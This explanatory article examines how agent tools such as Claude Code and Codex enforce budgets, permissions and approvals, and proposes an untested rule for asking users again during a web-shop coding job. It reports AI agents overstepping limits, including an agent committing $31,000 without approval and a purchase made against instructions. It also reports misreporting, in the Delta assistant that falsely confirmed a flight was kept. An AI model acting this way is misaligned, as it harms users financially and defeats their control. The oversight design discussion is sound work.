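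Experienced users of Claude Code approve less than beginners but interrupt more. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. In Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the share rises to more than 40 per cent with experience. Experienced users also interrupt the agent in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for beginners. They seem to move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in, which is close to management by exception. But some of the change may be people adjusting the settings to their taste, according to the study's text, which The Greek Courier reprinted. The study doesn't show whether the work of those who approved less turned out better or worse, and people who disliked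 the agent had presumably stopped using it before they became experienced.

Burglar alarms present the same difficulty. Rentier Digital's *I click yes 47 times a day in Claude Code*, a blog post, attributes to a policing research centre the finding that 94 to 98 per cent of burglar-alarm activations are false. As a result, police respond more slowly and homeowners stop checking. The evidence is second-hand and only loosely comparable, since a false burglar alarm is a mistake by the device, while an approved request may have been a reasonable question. Even if 96 per cent of alarms are false, answering them all is worthwhile when a missed burglary costs more than 25 times as much as a wasted trip, but people may stop answering anyway.

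Anthropic's figures contain one encouraging sign for tolerances. Users reject only 3 per cent of requests about individual actions but 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Plans may contain more to object to, but they also come up less often and give the user something worth deciding, as would a question about a breached tolerance. Anthropic doesn't report how often users refuse an overrun of a given size, which an approver would need to know to replace the invented 0.4 in the formula for the owner's agreement.

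## What do agent tools do today when a limit is reached?

When an agent reaches a limit, current tools usually stop the run, block the action or ask the user about that action alone. Most limits apply to a single action or a running total. Few compare the run with the plan the user approved, so an agent can stray far from it without reaching a limit.

Anthropic's *CLI reference* lists the limits a user can set when starting Claude Code from the command line. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* covers Codex, a rival coding agent. *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, gives budget advice to companies that build their own agents.

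| Limit | What the program checks | Who sets it | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's budget cap | Estimated spending on the model during this run | The user | The run stops |
| Claude Code's turn limit | The number of turns | The user | The run stops |
| Claude Code's permission rules | Each use of a tool | The user or the user's organisation | The program allows the action, blocks it or asks |
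| Codex's sandbox and approval policy | Edits outside the working folder, and use of the network | The user, within any rules from an administrator | Codex asks the user or a reviewing agent, or the action fails |
| The budgets AWS recommends | Spending per cycle, per task and per day | The company that runs the agent | The system slows the agent down or stops it |

### Budget caps and turn limits

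The web shop's owner could start Claude Code with a $20 budget cap. The program estimates the cost of its model calls and ends the run once the total reaches the cap. The total includes spending by subagents, which are helpers that the main agent starts. At the cap, Claude Code starts no new subagents and stops any still running in the background.

The cap is a hard but approximate limit. Anthropic warns that the estimate can differ from the bill and that spending can pass the cap, so users should leave some headroom. Calls already in progress probably explain some of the overshoot. If ten subagents each had a 50-cent call in progress when the total reached a $20 cap, the final total could be $25.

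Resuming a stopped conversation resets the count to zero. Suppose each file costs 90 cents to convert, as the first ten did. The cap stops the run during the 23rd file. If the owner resumes it with the same cap, the remaining work costs about $16 and brings the total to $36. That is 80 per cent over the approved budget, although the second run stays under its cap. Resuming therefore has much the same effect as rebaselining. It counts as re-approval if the owner looked at the figures first, but not if a script restarted the job automatically.

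A turn is one round in which the model chooses what to do and the program carries it out. Claude Code has no turn limit unless the user sets one. A turn limit has the same weakness as other limits on the number of actions.

Claude Code's budget cap and turn limit work only in print mode, which carries out a task without an interactive session. A cap is most useful there because nobody may be watching, which also explains why the program stops instead of asking. Neither limit applies in an interactive session, where the owner could answer a question about money.

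### Permission rules

Claude Code users can list which tools the agent may use without asking and which it may not use at all. For unsupervised runs, they can also set the program to refuse any request that would otherwise need a user's approval, so the agent has to work without that action.

A rule against a particular command blocks only calls that match it as written. If the owner forbids the standard command for deleting files, the agent may still be able to delete them with a short script. It is safer to list the permitted commands instead, as with folders.

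Codex has two layers of control. The first is a sandbox, a set of restrictions that the operating system enforces on whatever the agent runs. By default, the agent can read and change files in its workspace, normally the folder where the user started it, but can't use the network. The second layer is an approval policy, which determines when Codex stops to ask. OpenAI describes three common ones:

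- Under "untrusted", Codex asks before running any command outside a trusted set.
- Under "on-request", it works freely inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to go further.
- Under "never", it doesn't ask, and has to do what it can within the sandbox.

OpenAI recommends the second policy for folders under version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file. For other folders, Codex suggests starting with read-only permission. This fits the basic rule for when to ask, because a mistake does less harm when the user can easily undo it.

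A sandbox restricts where the agent works but not how much it does there. With the default settings, Codex could convert 400 files in its workspace instead of 40 without asking about the extra 360. Codex may also have some control over quantity, since *Codex Source Dive (V)*, a reading of its source code, describes a feature called goals as "budget-aware".

Codex can also ask before it uses an outside app, and it always asks if the app's developer has labelled the action as destructive. That protection depends on the developer labelling actions correctly.

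### Amazon's advice on budgets

AWS recommends checking the budget before each call, because an alert that arrives afterwards can't prevent the spending. It doesn't prescribe a formula, but a simple version would refuse a call when

S + c > B

where S is the amount spent so far, c is the most the next call could cost and B is the budget. Suppose the agent has spent $19.80 of its $20 and the next call could cost 50 cents. A check beforehand stops the run at $19.80, while a check afterwards could let it reach $20.30. The stricter check sometimes stops a run that would have finished within budget, because most calls cost less than the maximum.

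The guidance calls for three budgets. A company might allow $2 for each cycle of the agent's loop, $25 for each task and $100 for each day (these figures are invented). The first catches a single cycle that costs too much, and the second catches a task that uses too many ordinary cycles. Five tasks at $24 each would all stay within the task budget, but the fifth would take the day's spending past $100.

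AWS also recommends a cap on the number of tool calls, since each one can cost money and produce text that the model has to process. When the text stored in the agent's memory approaches the model's limit, the system should summarise it, which also reduces the cost of later calls to the model.

These controls should run outside the agent. AWS suggests placing the rules at the gateway between the agent and its tools, so that nobody can get round a budget by persuading the model to ignore it. An instruction such as "don't spend more than $20" doesn't prevent this if the agent decides whether to follow it.

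As spending approaches the daily limit, the system should slow the agent down before stopping it. AWS sees slowdowns as a response to sustained heavy use, and automatic cutoffs as a response to individual runs that have gone wrong. The distinction matters because slowing a task doesn't make it cheaper. At 70 cents a file, the web shop's 40 files cost $28 at any speed. If the system halved the agent's speed after 30 files, the job would take 3 hours and 45 minutes instead of 3 hours. The delay would help only if someone used the extra time to look at the job.

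AWS recommends that a person review the likely cost and give approval before a company gives an agent an expensive new tool, a more powerful model or greater freedom to act. Project managers would call this a gate. When a task reaches its budget, AWS recommends a cutoff and doesn't tell the company to consider approving more money.

### The web shop under these limits

Suppose the owner starts the agent in the shop's main folder with limits like these, including a $20 cap and no network access. The six events that might happen during her meeting would then turn out as follows:

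| Event | Limit that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A 41st file needs converting | None, because it is inside the workspace | The agent converts it |
| One line must change in a third folder | None, because the main folder contains all three | The agent changes it |
| Spending reaches $9 after 10 files | None, because the total is below $20 | The agent carries on |
| Spending reaches $20 with 39 files done | The budget cap | The run stops |
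| The agent finishes for $6 without running tests | None, because there is no lower limit | The run ends normally |
| A test needs the live database | The network rule, if the database is on another machine | The program blocks the test or asks her |

Four of the six events trigger no response, including the $36 forecast, which she would probably most want to know about. The budget cap is triggered when the agent has one file left, but at that point she would almost certainly have agreed to another 50 cents.

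She could improve on this by choosing narrower settings. Claude Code lets a user start in one folder and add another, so she could leave the third outside the agent's working area. A lower cap would also make the agent stop earlier. But no setting in the table above would make the agent ask her about a forecast overrun, because the programs add up spending without tracking how many files the agent has finished.

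### Checks against the user's request

Some of OpenAI's controls take account of what the user asked for. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that Codex users can have a second agent decide whether to grant eligible requests to leave the sandbox. The main agent still works under the same restrictions.

The reviewer looks for signs that the agent is leaking data, searching for passwords, weakening security or destroying something. It refuses critical-risk actions. High-risk actions can go ahead only if the user has given enough authorisation and no rule forbids them, while less risky actions can go ahead if the policy allows. If the review fails or takes too long, the action doesn't run. The extra model calls can also add to the user's usage.

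The test of authorisation is closer to a comparison with the approved plan than a simple count is. If the owner had asked the agent to delete an old database, the reviewer could treat that deletion differently from one she had never mentioned. But the reviewer checks only actions that already need approval. If the agent converted files in the workspace by a method the owner had rejected, the conversion would not be sent for review.

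OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes another way to compare an agent's actions with the user's request, this time after a security alert. An alert on one of the company's computers can lead an AI triage agent to examine Codex's logs, including the original request, commands, approvals and results. This can help an investigator decide whether Codex was doing what the user wanted. However, the user isn't asked for a new decision, and the action may already have caused harm.

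### Proving that a purchase was authorised

Purchases are harder to control because the agent's developer, the shop and the payment company each see only part of the transaction. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway.

The shop may not notice that an agent is buying against the user's instructions. Many websites let an app act for a user through an access token, a piece of data that shows the user has given the app access to an account. The user may have approved that access weeks earlier. The token is still valid when the agent reaches the checkout, but it doesn't record today's instruction not to buy. It therefore proves that the agent may use the account, but not that it has authority to make this purchase.

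Luitel proposes a way to make the instruction travel with the transaction:

1. The agent's provider keeps the user's original words and turns them into limits that other companies' systems can apply. For the shirt, these might be 15 minutes of searching, no purchase and no passing of spending power to another agent. The user checks and approves this version.
2. The provider links the user's account, the agent and the task in an authorisation record and signs it digitally. The signature lets the shop and the payment company confirm who issued the record and whether anyone has altered it.
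3. A temporary reference number for the task accompanies every request. The number gives the agent no authority by itself, but it lets investigators connect the different companies' records.
4. The shop checks the signed record at the checkout. If the limits forbid a purchase, the shop refuses it, even though the agent has access to the account.
5. Each company records the decision in a form that reveals later changes, and the user receives a receipt in plain language.

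If the user did want a shirt, the same kind of record could allow one purchase of up to $30 from any of three named shops before midnight. The checkout would compare the price, the shop and the time with the record. A $31 shirt would exceed the limit, so the agent would have to ask for new approval. The EU's online payment rules similarly let a customer authenticate a maximum beforehand. The limit should also cover the total for the task, or the agent could buy two shirts at $20 each.

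According to Luitel, Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) creates records that can show the user's approved limits and the information each participant received, which would help settle a dispute. The protocol doesn't determine who bears the loss, how long companies must keep the records or how anyone can retrieve them later.

The broader proposal also has weaknesses. The shop has to perform the check, although it profits from the sale. The provider has to translate the request correctly, and a user who approves the result without reading it may authorise something she never wanted. Keeping her original words at least lets an investigator find the mistake. A shop can also verify that a shirt costs less than $30 far more easily than it can verify that the shirt is the kind she had in mind.

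Public rules are at an early stage. International Business Times' *AI Agents Are Buying Things Online* (2026) reports that by late August 2026, a 40-member industry body governed the standard that agents use to spend money, while the US government had issued no rules. A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct NIST, the federal standards agency, to find or develop ways to verify that a user had delegated authority. Luitel objects that the bill doesn't expressly require evidence linking the records of all the companies involved. NIST's own first project concentrates on agents inside organisations, so it doesn't yet address purchases like the shirt.

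### When an agent commits its user to more

In one reported case, a user asked an agent to help secure a meeting at Davos, the Swiss resort that hosts an annual gathering of business and political leaders. The agent found suitable people, contacted them and negotiated, then agreed to a $31,000 sponsorship without the user's approval. CommBox's *An AI Agent Just Spent $31K Without Approval. Here's What That Means* attributes the story to the New York Times. This is a second-hand account from a company that sells customer-service software and argues for stronger controls on AI. The account leaves unclear whether the user had to pay.

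A cap on model spending would probably have missed the sponsorship, because writing a few dozen emails can cost very little. A payment limit could have blocked the transfer, but perhaps only after the agent had made the promise. A ban on agreeing to any payment without the user's approval would fit the case. A separate program would have to check each message before it was sent, which is harder than adding up dollars because the program must recognise a promise in ordinary prose. Asking the user to approve every email would be simpler, but she might soon stop reading them carefully.

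A money limit can also miss a mistake that results in a refund. In August 2026 a Delta passenger asked the airline's AI assistant to cancel her outbound flight from New York to Los Angeles and keep the return. The assistant confirmed that the return was still booked. Her refund notice, reproduced in View from the Wing's *Delta's AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe* (2026), shows that Delta had cancelled both flights and refunded all 32,400 miles and $11.20 in taxes. She said replacing the flight home would cost almost twice as much.

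The agent belonged to the airline, not to her, but the case shows why scope needs its own check. A spending cap would not have stopped the cancellation, because it produced a refund. Comparing the flights being cancelled with the one she had named would have caught the error before it took effect. View from the Wing suggests the system may have had to convert her round trip into a one-way ticket at a new price. In that case, it should have quoted the price and asked her to confirm before cancelling anything, much as a California repair shop must when it finds another broken part.

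United Airlines set a stricter limit on 11 November 2026, when it announced that it would block third-party AI agents from making reservations, partly because they might make unintended purchases. Customers can still use AI to search for flights, but a person must make the final booking, according to Islands' *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents From Booking* (2026). The rule gives agents no tolerance, even when a customer has approved the exact flight and price. United may also have a financial motive. JetBlue's president said airlines were concerned that AI intermediaries might eventually demand payment for bookings, and United's chief executive confirmed this.

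## How could a rule for asking the user again be written?

Current tools would have missed four of the six events in the web shop because they don't compare a run with its approved plan. A rule that made this comparison would need a forecast of the final cost, a list of what the agent may touch, and a list of the kinds of action that always require consent, however small. Researchers and AI companies have published versions of each part since 2025, but these have had little testing on agents that work for real users.

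### Published proposals

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, offers perhaps the shortest complete rule. An agent should escalate when

p < τ, or the action is irreversible, or cost > B

where p is the estimated chance of success, τ is a confidence threshold, and B is the amount the agent may spend without asking. Any one of these conditions is enough.

Roitman suggests a threshold of 0.9 for a medical agent and 0.5 for one that summarises text. Under the formula 1 − A/L, which DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested, the first threshold suits an agent whose mistakes are ten times as bad as asking a question, and the second suits one whose mistakes are twice as bad. But the condition works only if p is accurate, and agents tend to greatly overestimate their chances of success.

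The cost condition leaves open whether "cost" means money already spent or a forecast. Roitman does recommend watching the rate of spending, and gives the example of an agent that has used 80 per cent of its budget to do 30 per cent of its task. A straight-line forecast would put the final cost at about 2.7 times the budget, although the agent hasn't exceeded the budget yet.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) focuses more on what happens after such a rule applies. Its governing program can interrupt an agent in six ways. One is "escalate", in which the program sends the decision to a person or another authority and suspends the run until an answer arrives. Besides saying yes or no, the approver can, for example, let the agent continue with fewer permissions or send it back to an earlier checkpoint.

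OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, requires an agent and its user to share a "scope of autonomy". A record of the scope should list the allowed tools, the latest finishing time and the maximum cost. In one example, the assistant offers to book a business trip to London within 24 hours for up to $4,000, then waits for the user to agree. An agent that can't finish within the scope must ask for a wider one, even if going ahead seems to be in the user's interest. The record has no field for a forecast, so the timing of that request depends largely on how early the model detects that it will need more.

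*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) comes closer to PRINCE2. Its triggers for reconsidering a task include a delegate's finding that it will need more resources than its budget allows. According to the paper, this is likely to happen often because precise budgets are hard to set for complex work. The system may then automatically reassign reversible work to another agent, but an irreversible failure in a critical task has to stop the run or go to a person.

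Other proposals use conditions instead of numbers. Under *Think Before You Act* (2026), an agent escalates if a rule prohibits the action, if nobody could undo it, or if the agent can't tell whether the rules permit it. *Anumati* (2026) covers consent between agents and the services they use. An agent must renew its consent when the service changes its policy, when the agent's capabilities change, or when the agent starts to act for a different person.

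The tests so far have been narrow. Tallam tested the software that makes the decisions. In the tests, it took a few microseconds per decision and never let an agent receive more authority than its delegator had. The whole system has not yet been tested with working agents. *AESP* (2026), a proposed economic protocol for agents, describes *Intelligent AI Delegation* as a conceptual framework that leaves implementation open.

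*Agent Contracts* (2026) tested three working agents, each with a share of a common budget, as they researched, analysed and reported on 50 topics. The shares didn't add up to more than the total in any trial. One agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the program stopped it. This is reasonable evidence that software can divide and enforce a budget, with some overshoot, but the experiment didn't measure whether users were asked about the changes they cared about.

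### An illustrative rule for the web shop

The rule below is an illustration for the 40-file job. Nobody has tested it, and another job would need different figures.

| Part of the rule | Setting |
|---|---|
| Original baseline | 40 files, $20 and 3 hours, unchanged until the job ends |
| Current baseline | The same figures at first; only the owner's approval changes them |
| Cost trigger | A forecast more than 25 per cent above the current baseline, or one that passes $30, $40 or any further $10 step |
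| Time trigger | Forecast working time more than 25 per cent above the current baseline (at first, 3 hours 45 minutes), not counting time spent waiting for an answer |
| Permitted places | The checkout folder, the catalogue folder and one named test database |
| Always ask first | Live data, new recipients of data or messages, and anything the agent can't undo |
| Hard limit | Actual spending of $4 more than the next cost trigger (at first, $29) |
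| Expiry | 24 hours after the owner's latest approval |

If F is the forecast total, C the cost in the current baseline and M the next $10 step, the agent has to ask about cost when

F > 1.25 × C or F > M

The 25 per cent comes from the earlier estimate of what a question and an unwanted overrun would cost the owner. Each $10 step is 50 per cent of the original $20, so the rule uses both baselines, much as the US law on defence programmes does.

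The program around the agent calculates the forecast from the money spent and the number of files that pass their tests. It starts forecasting after the tenth file, because earlier forecasts would be too erratic. The rule has no trigger based on confidence, because a falling estimate of success has been a poor sign of failure. The time trigger may be too loose, because agents often overestimate how long a job will take. Records of similar jobs would be a better baseline than the agent's estimate, if the owner has them.

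New recipients are on the list because the user can't take information back by refusing later. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that shares a user's address with one provider while trying to reserve a table at a restaurant. If the attempt fails, that provider still has the address, even if the user would have preferred a different restaurant.

The rule can let the agent delete some things without asking the user again. OpenAI recommends making a backup before an irreversible step, and a good backup may make the step reversible. The program should test that the backup works before treating the step as reversible.

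### What the owner sees, and what happens until she answers

Suppose the first 10 files cost $9, so the forecast is $36. The request to the owner might contain:

- What changed: the files cost 90 cents each instead of 50, because their tests also needed corrections.
- The forecast: $36 for all 40 files. She originally approved $20, and the agent has spent $9.
- Her options: finish everything for about $36, convert 12 more files and stop at about $20, or stop now.
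- The cost of stopping: the 10 converted files work with the old ones, so she keeps what she has paid for. The other 30 stay in JavaScript.

Roitman's version of such a message includes the original task, the progress so far, the reason for escalating, a suggested next step and the saved state from which the run can resume. It would also help to include the cost of stopping. Without it, the user might approve $36 only because she assumes that stopping would lose the first $9.

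When the agent asks to change something outside the permitted places, she also needs to know what access she would be giving and whether the agent could manage with less. Zhou and Zhang (2026) give this advice in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* and also recommend grouping related operations into one request. If a feature needs edits to three files in a new folder, she should get one question about the feature instead of three about files.

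The agent has to reach a safe state before it waits. In the web shop, this means the converted files pass their tests, no command is running, and no set of linked changes is half finished. The agent may spend up to $4 to reach that state. If finishing the linked changes would cost more than that, the agent goes back to a checkpoint saved before they began.

If the connection to an outside service fails before a reply arrives, an agent may not be able to tell whether the service completed an action. Zhou and Zhang recommend that the system record the request and treat any money or quantity reserved for it as possibly used. Otherwise the agent might repeat a purchase that had already gone through.

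Under this rule, the agent never treats the user's silence as agreement. If the question is about cost, the agent pauses all chargeable work until the user replies. If it is about one line in a third folder, the agent can keep working on files that don't depend on the answer. After 24 hours the approval expires, and the program closes the job in its safe state with a note about the remaining work.

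*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) allows a default when a person doesn't answer in time. In its example, a customer with two orders mentions cancelling only one, so the support agent asks a question with a short list of possible answers. A default avoids waiting, but the web shop's default should always be something the owner has already approved, such as leaving the third folder alone.

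The expiry date also stops an old approval from carrying over into later work. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies reported incidents, identifies 44 in which a grant outlasted its original conditions. In 28 of them, agents carried earlier access into activities beyond its original scope.

When the owner approves a request, its figures replace the current baseline and a new 24-hour period starts. Approval doesn't change the original baseline or give access to anything the request didn't mention. If the owner approves $36, a 25 per cent tolerance alone would let the agent go up to $45 before asking again, but it has to ask at $40, the next step measured from the original $20.

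Actions already in a queue need a fresh check whenever the terms change. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes giving each set of terms a version number. A program checks the number just before an action takes effect and rejects the action if the number is out of date. In Shajari's test with simulated share trading, the check blocked outdated orders before they reached the broker. In the web shop, the same check would stop a message that was waiting to go out when the owner withdrew permission to send it.

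### Four cases

The first 10 files cost $5.75, so the forecast is $23, which is 15 per cent over the $20 baseline. This is below the $25 limit, so the agent continues without asking. On the figures used to set the tolerance, the owner would refuse such an overrun 6 times in 100, so continuing costs her an average of $1.80 in unwanted work, compared with $3 for a question. The agent reports the overrun in the final note and leaves the baseline at $20. If the forecast later reaches $26, the program then measures a deviation of 30 per cent, rather than the 13 per cent it would measure from a baseline of $23.

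The agent asks to include a folder of search pages, and the owner approves a 20 per cent rise in the total, from $20 to $24. Later she agrees to add the returns pages, which raises it another 20 per cent to $28.80. The new files then need more tests than expected, and the forecast rises to $34.56. This is 20 per cent above the current baseline and within its tolerance, which extends to $36, but it is past the $30 step, so the agent asks again. The request shows that the total is 72.8 per cent above the original $20.

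That figure could make the job look worse managed than it was, since she chose to add two folders. The request should separate the $8.80 she approved for them from the new overrun of $5.76. If she agrees, she would next be asked when the forecast reaches $40. With a tolerance on the current baseline alone, the forecast could reach $43.20 before she was asked again, which is more than twice what she originally approved.

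Suppose the named test database no longer works, and the agent finds another that would do the same job for the same money. The cost deviation is zero, but the agent has to ask because the second database isn't on the list. That database may be a harmless copy, or it may contain real customers' addresses. The program can block the agent's first connection to it without determining which.

The check has to use the database's actual address, because a name such as "test" proves little. Zhou and Zhang point out that a system can lose part of an approval when it turns the approval into a technical permission. If the agent's password opens every database on the server, the server will accept connections the owner never agreed to. The surrounding program therefore needs to check the address against the list before the agent connects.

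A breach can come halfway through a linked change. Suppose the first 30 files cost $16, which puts the forecast total at about $21. The next six cost $1.20 each and share a definition of what an order contains, so the checkout works only if all six are in the old form or all six are in the new one. After three of them, the agent has spent $19.60, the forecast total is about $26, and only the first 30 files can pass their tests.

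Finishing the other three will cost $3.60, which is within the $4 allowance. The agent finishes them and pauses with $23.20 spent. The program then recalculates, because its earlier forecast had left out the half-finished work. The result is still nearly $26, so the owner gets a question, at a point when the shop works and 36 files have been converted. If the new forecast had fallen to $25 or less, she wouldn't have needed one. A hard cap at $20 would have stopped the run during the fourth linked file and left the checkout broken.

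This approach fails if the agent can neither finish a change within its allowance nor undo it. Tallam describes the moment just before an action takes effect as the last point when a program can block it without repairing anything. The rule therefore requires the user's consent before such a change begins, even if the forecast is exactly on budget.

### Objections to numerical triggers

Numerical limits can miss a change in the kind of work being done, as the second database showed. The list of places and the categories that always need consent catch many such changes. Roitman also suggests recording the agent's main assumptions at the start and escalating immediately if the results contradict two or more of them. For the web shop, one assumption might be that the conversion won't change how the checkout calculates prices.

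Neither approach catches everything. An edit to a permitted file could still connect the shop to a different database, and to detect this the program would have to analyze what the code does or catch the connection during a test.

A series of acceptable steps can also lead somewhere the owner didn't intend. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) warns that operations a user approved individually can combine into a risk beyond the original consent. It proposes a system that checks new requests against the limits of earlier consent and learns reusable rules from the user's answers. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes cases in which an agent drifted from its goal too gradually for any single exchange to show it. A review at each $10 step might help, but only if the owner checks the work as well as the cost.

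Another objection is that users can't judge percentages. An owner who sets a tolerance of 25 per cent may never have considered what that means for her job. Before the work starts, the program can instead ask her how high the bill could go without her wanting to be told. It then converts her answer into a percentage for its own use and states any later request only in dollars, files and hours.

But she can't tell from a price in dollars whether $36 is reasonable for the work. She could compare it with prices from similar completed jobs, but a small shop may not have any. It is also unclear how many people would read the request properly, given how often testers approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

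If work is split between two agents and each holds a copy of the owner's $25 limit, they can spend $50 in total without either breaching it. In a similar example from Zhou and Zhang, a user authorises one purchase and two agents each buy the item. OpenAI requires helpers to follow the same scope as the main agent, but a rule about total spending also needs one shared count of what the agents have spent.

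The usual remedy is to divide the budget instead of copying it. If the main agent may spend B, keeps k for its own work and gives its helpers budgets b₁, b₂ and so on, then

k + b₁ + b₂ + … ≤ B

The web shop's main agent could keep $4 of the $20 and give four helpers $4 each. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) checks that the shares fit within the budget before any agent starts, and proves under stated assumptions that total spending stays within the original budget, even after retries. For a shared pool, Zhou and Zhang recommend that each agent reserve what it needs before acting. Checking the balance and reserving the money have to happen in a single step, so two agents can't both claim the last dollar.

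*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) notes that the monitor in *Agent Contracts* checks spending between actions, so one expensive call can still pass the limit before anyone knows its cost. Checking the budget before each call, as AWS advises, would reduce the risk. A shared count is also hard to maintain when the helpers belong to different companies, and retries can make it inaccurate. An agent that replans after a lost connection may send the same request in a different form, and the service may not recognise it as a repeat.

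Under this rule, the surrounding program does the counting, because an agent that reports its own figures may get them wrong. The agent also shouldn't be able to change the tests that determine which files are finished. *Intelligent AI Delegation* contrasts asking a delegate for its status with watching the effects of its work in files or databases, which it considers less intrusive but possibly less precise.

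Where no test exists, Roitman recommends having a separate agent check the work, because a model tends to be lenient with its own output. That helps, but a model judging the same work at different times can give it different marks. The 40 files make the web shop an easy case, since most of the progress can be counted. If the owner had asked for a study of why customers abandon their baskets, the program could still track what the agent had spent, but it could not measure as reliably how much of the study was finished. The cost forecast would then depend on somebody's judgement of the progress, possibly the agent's own.
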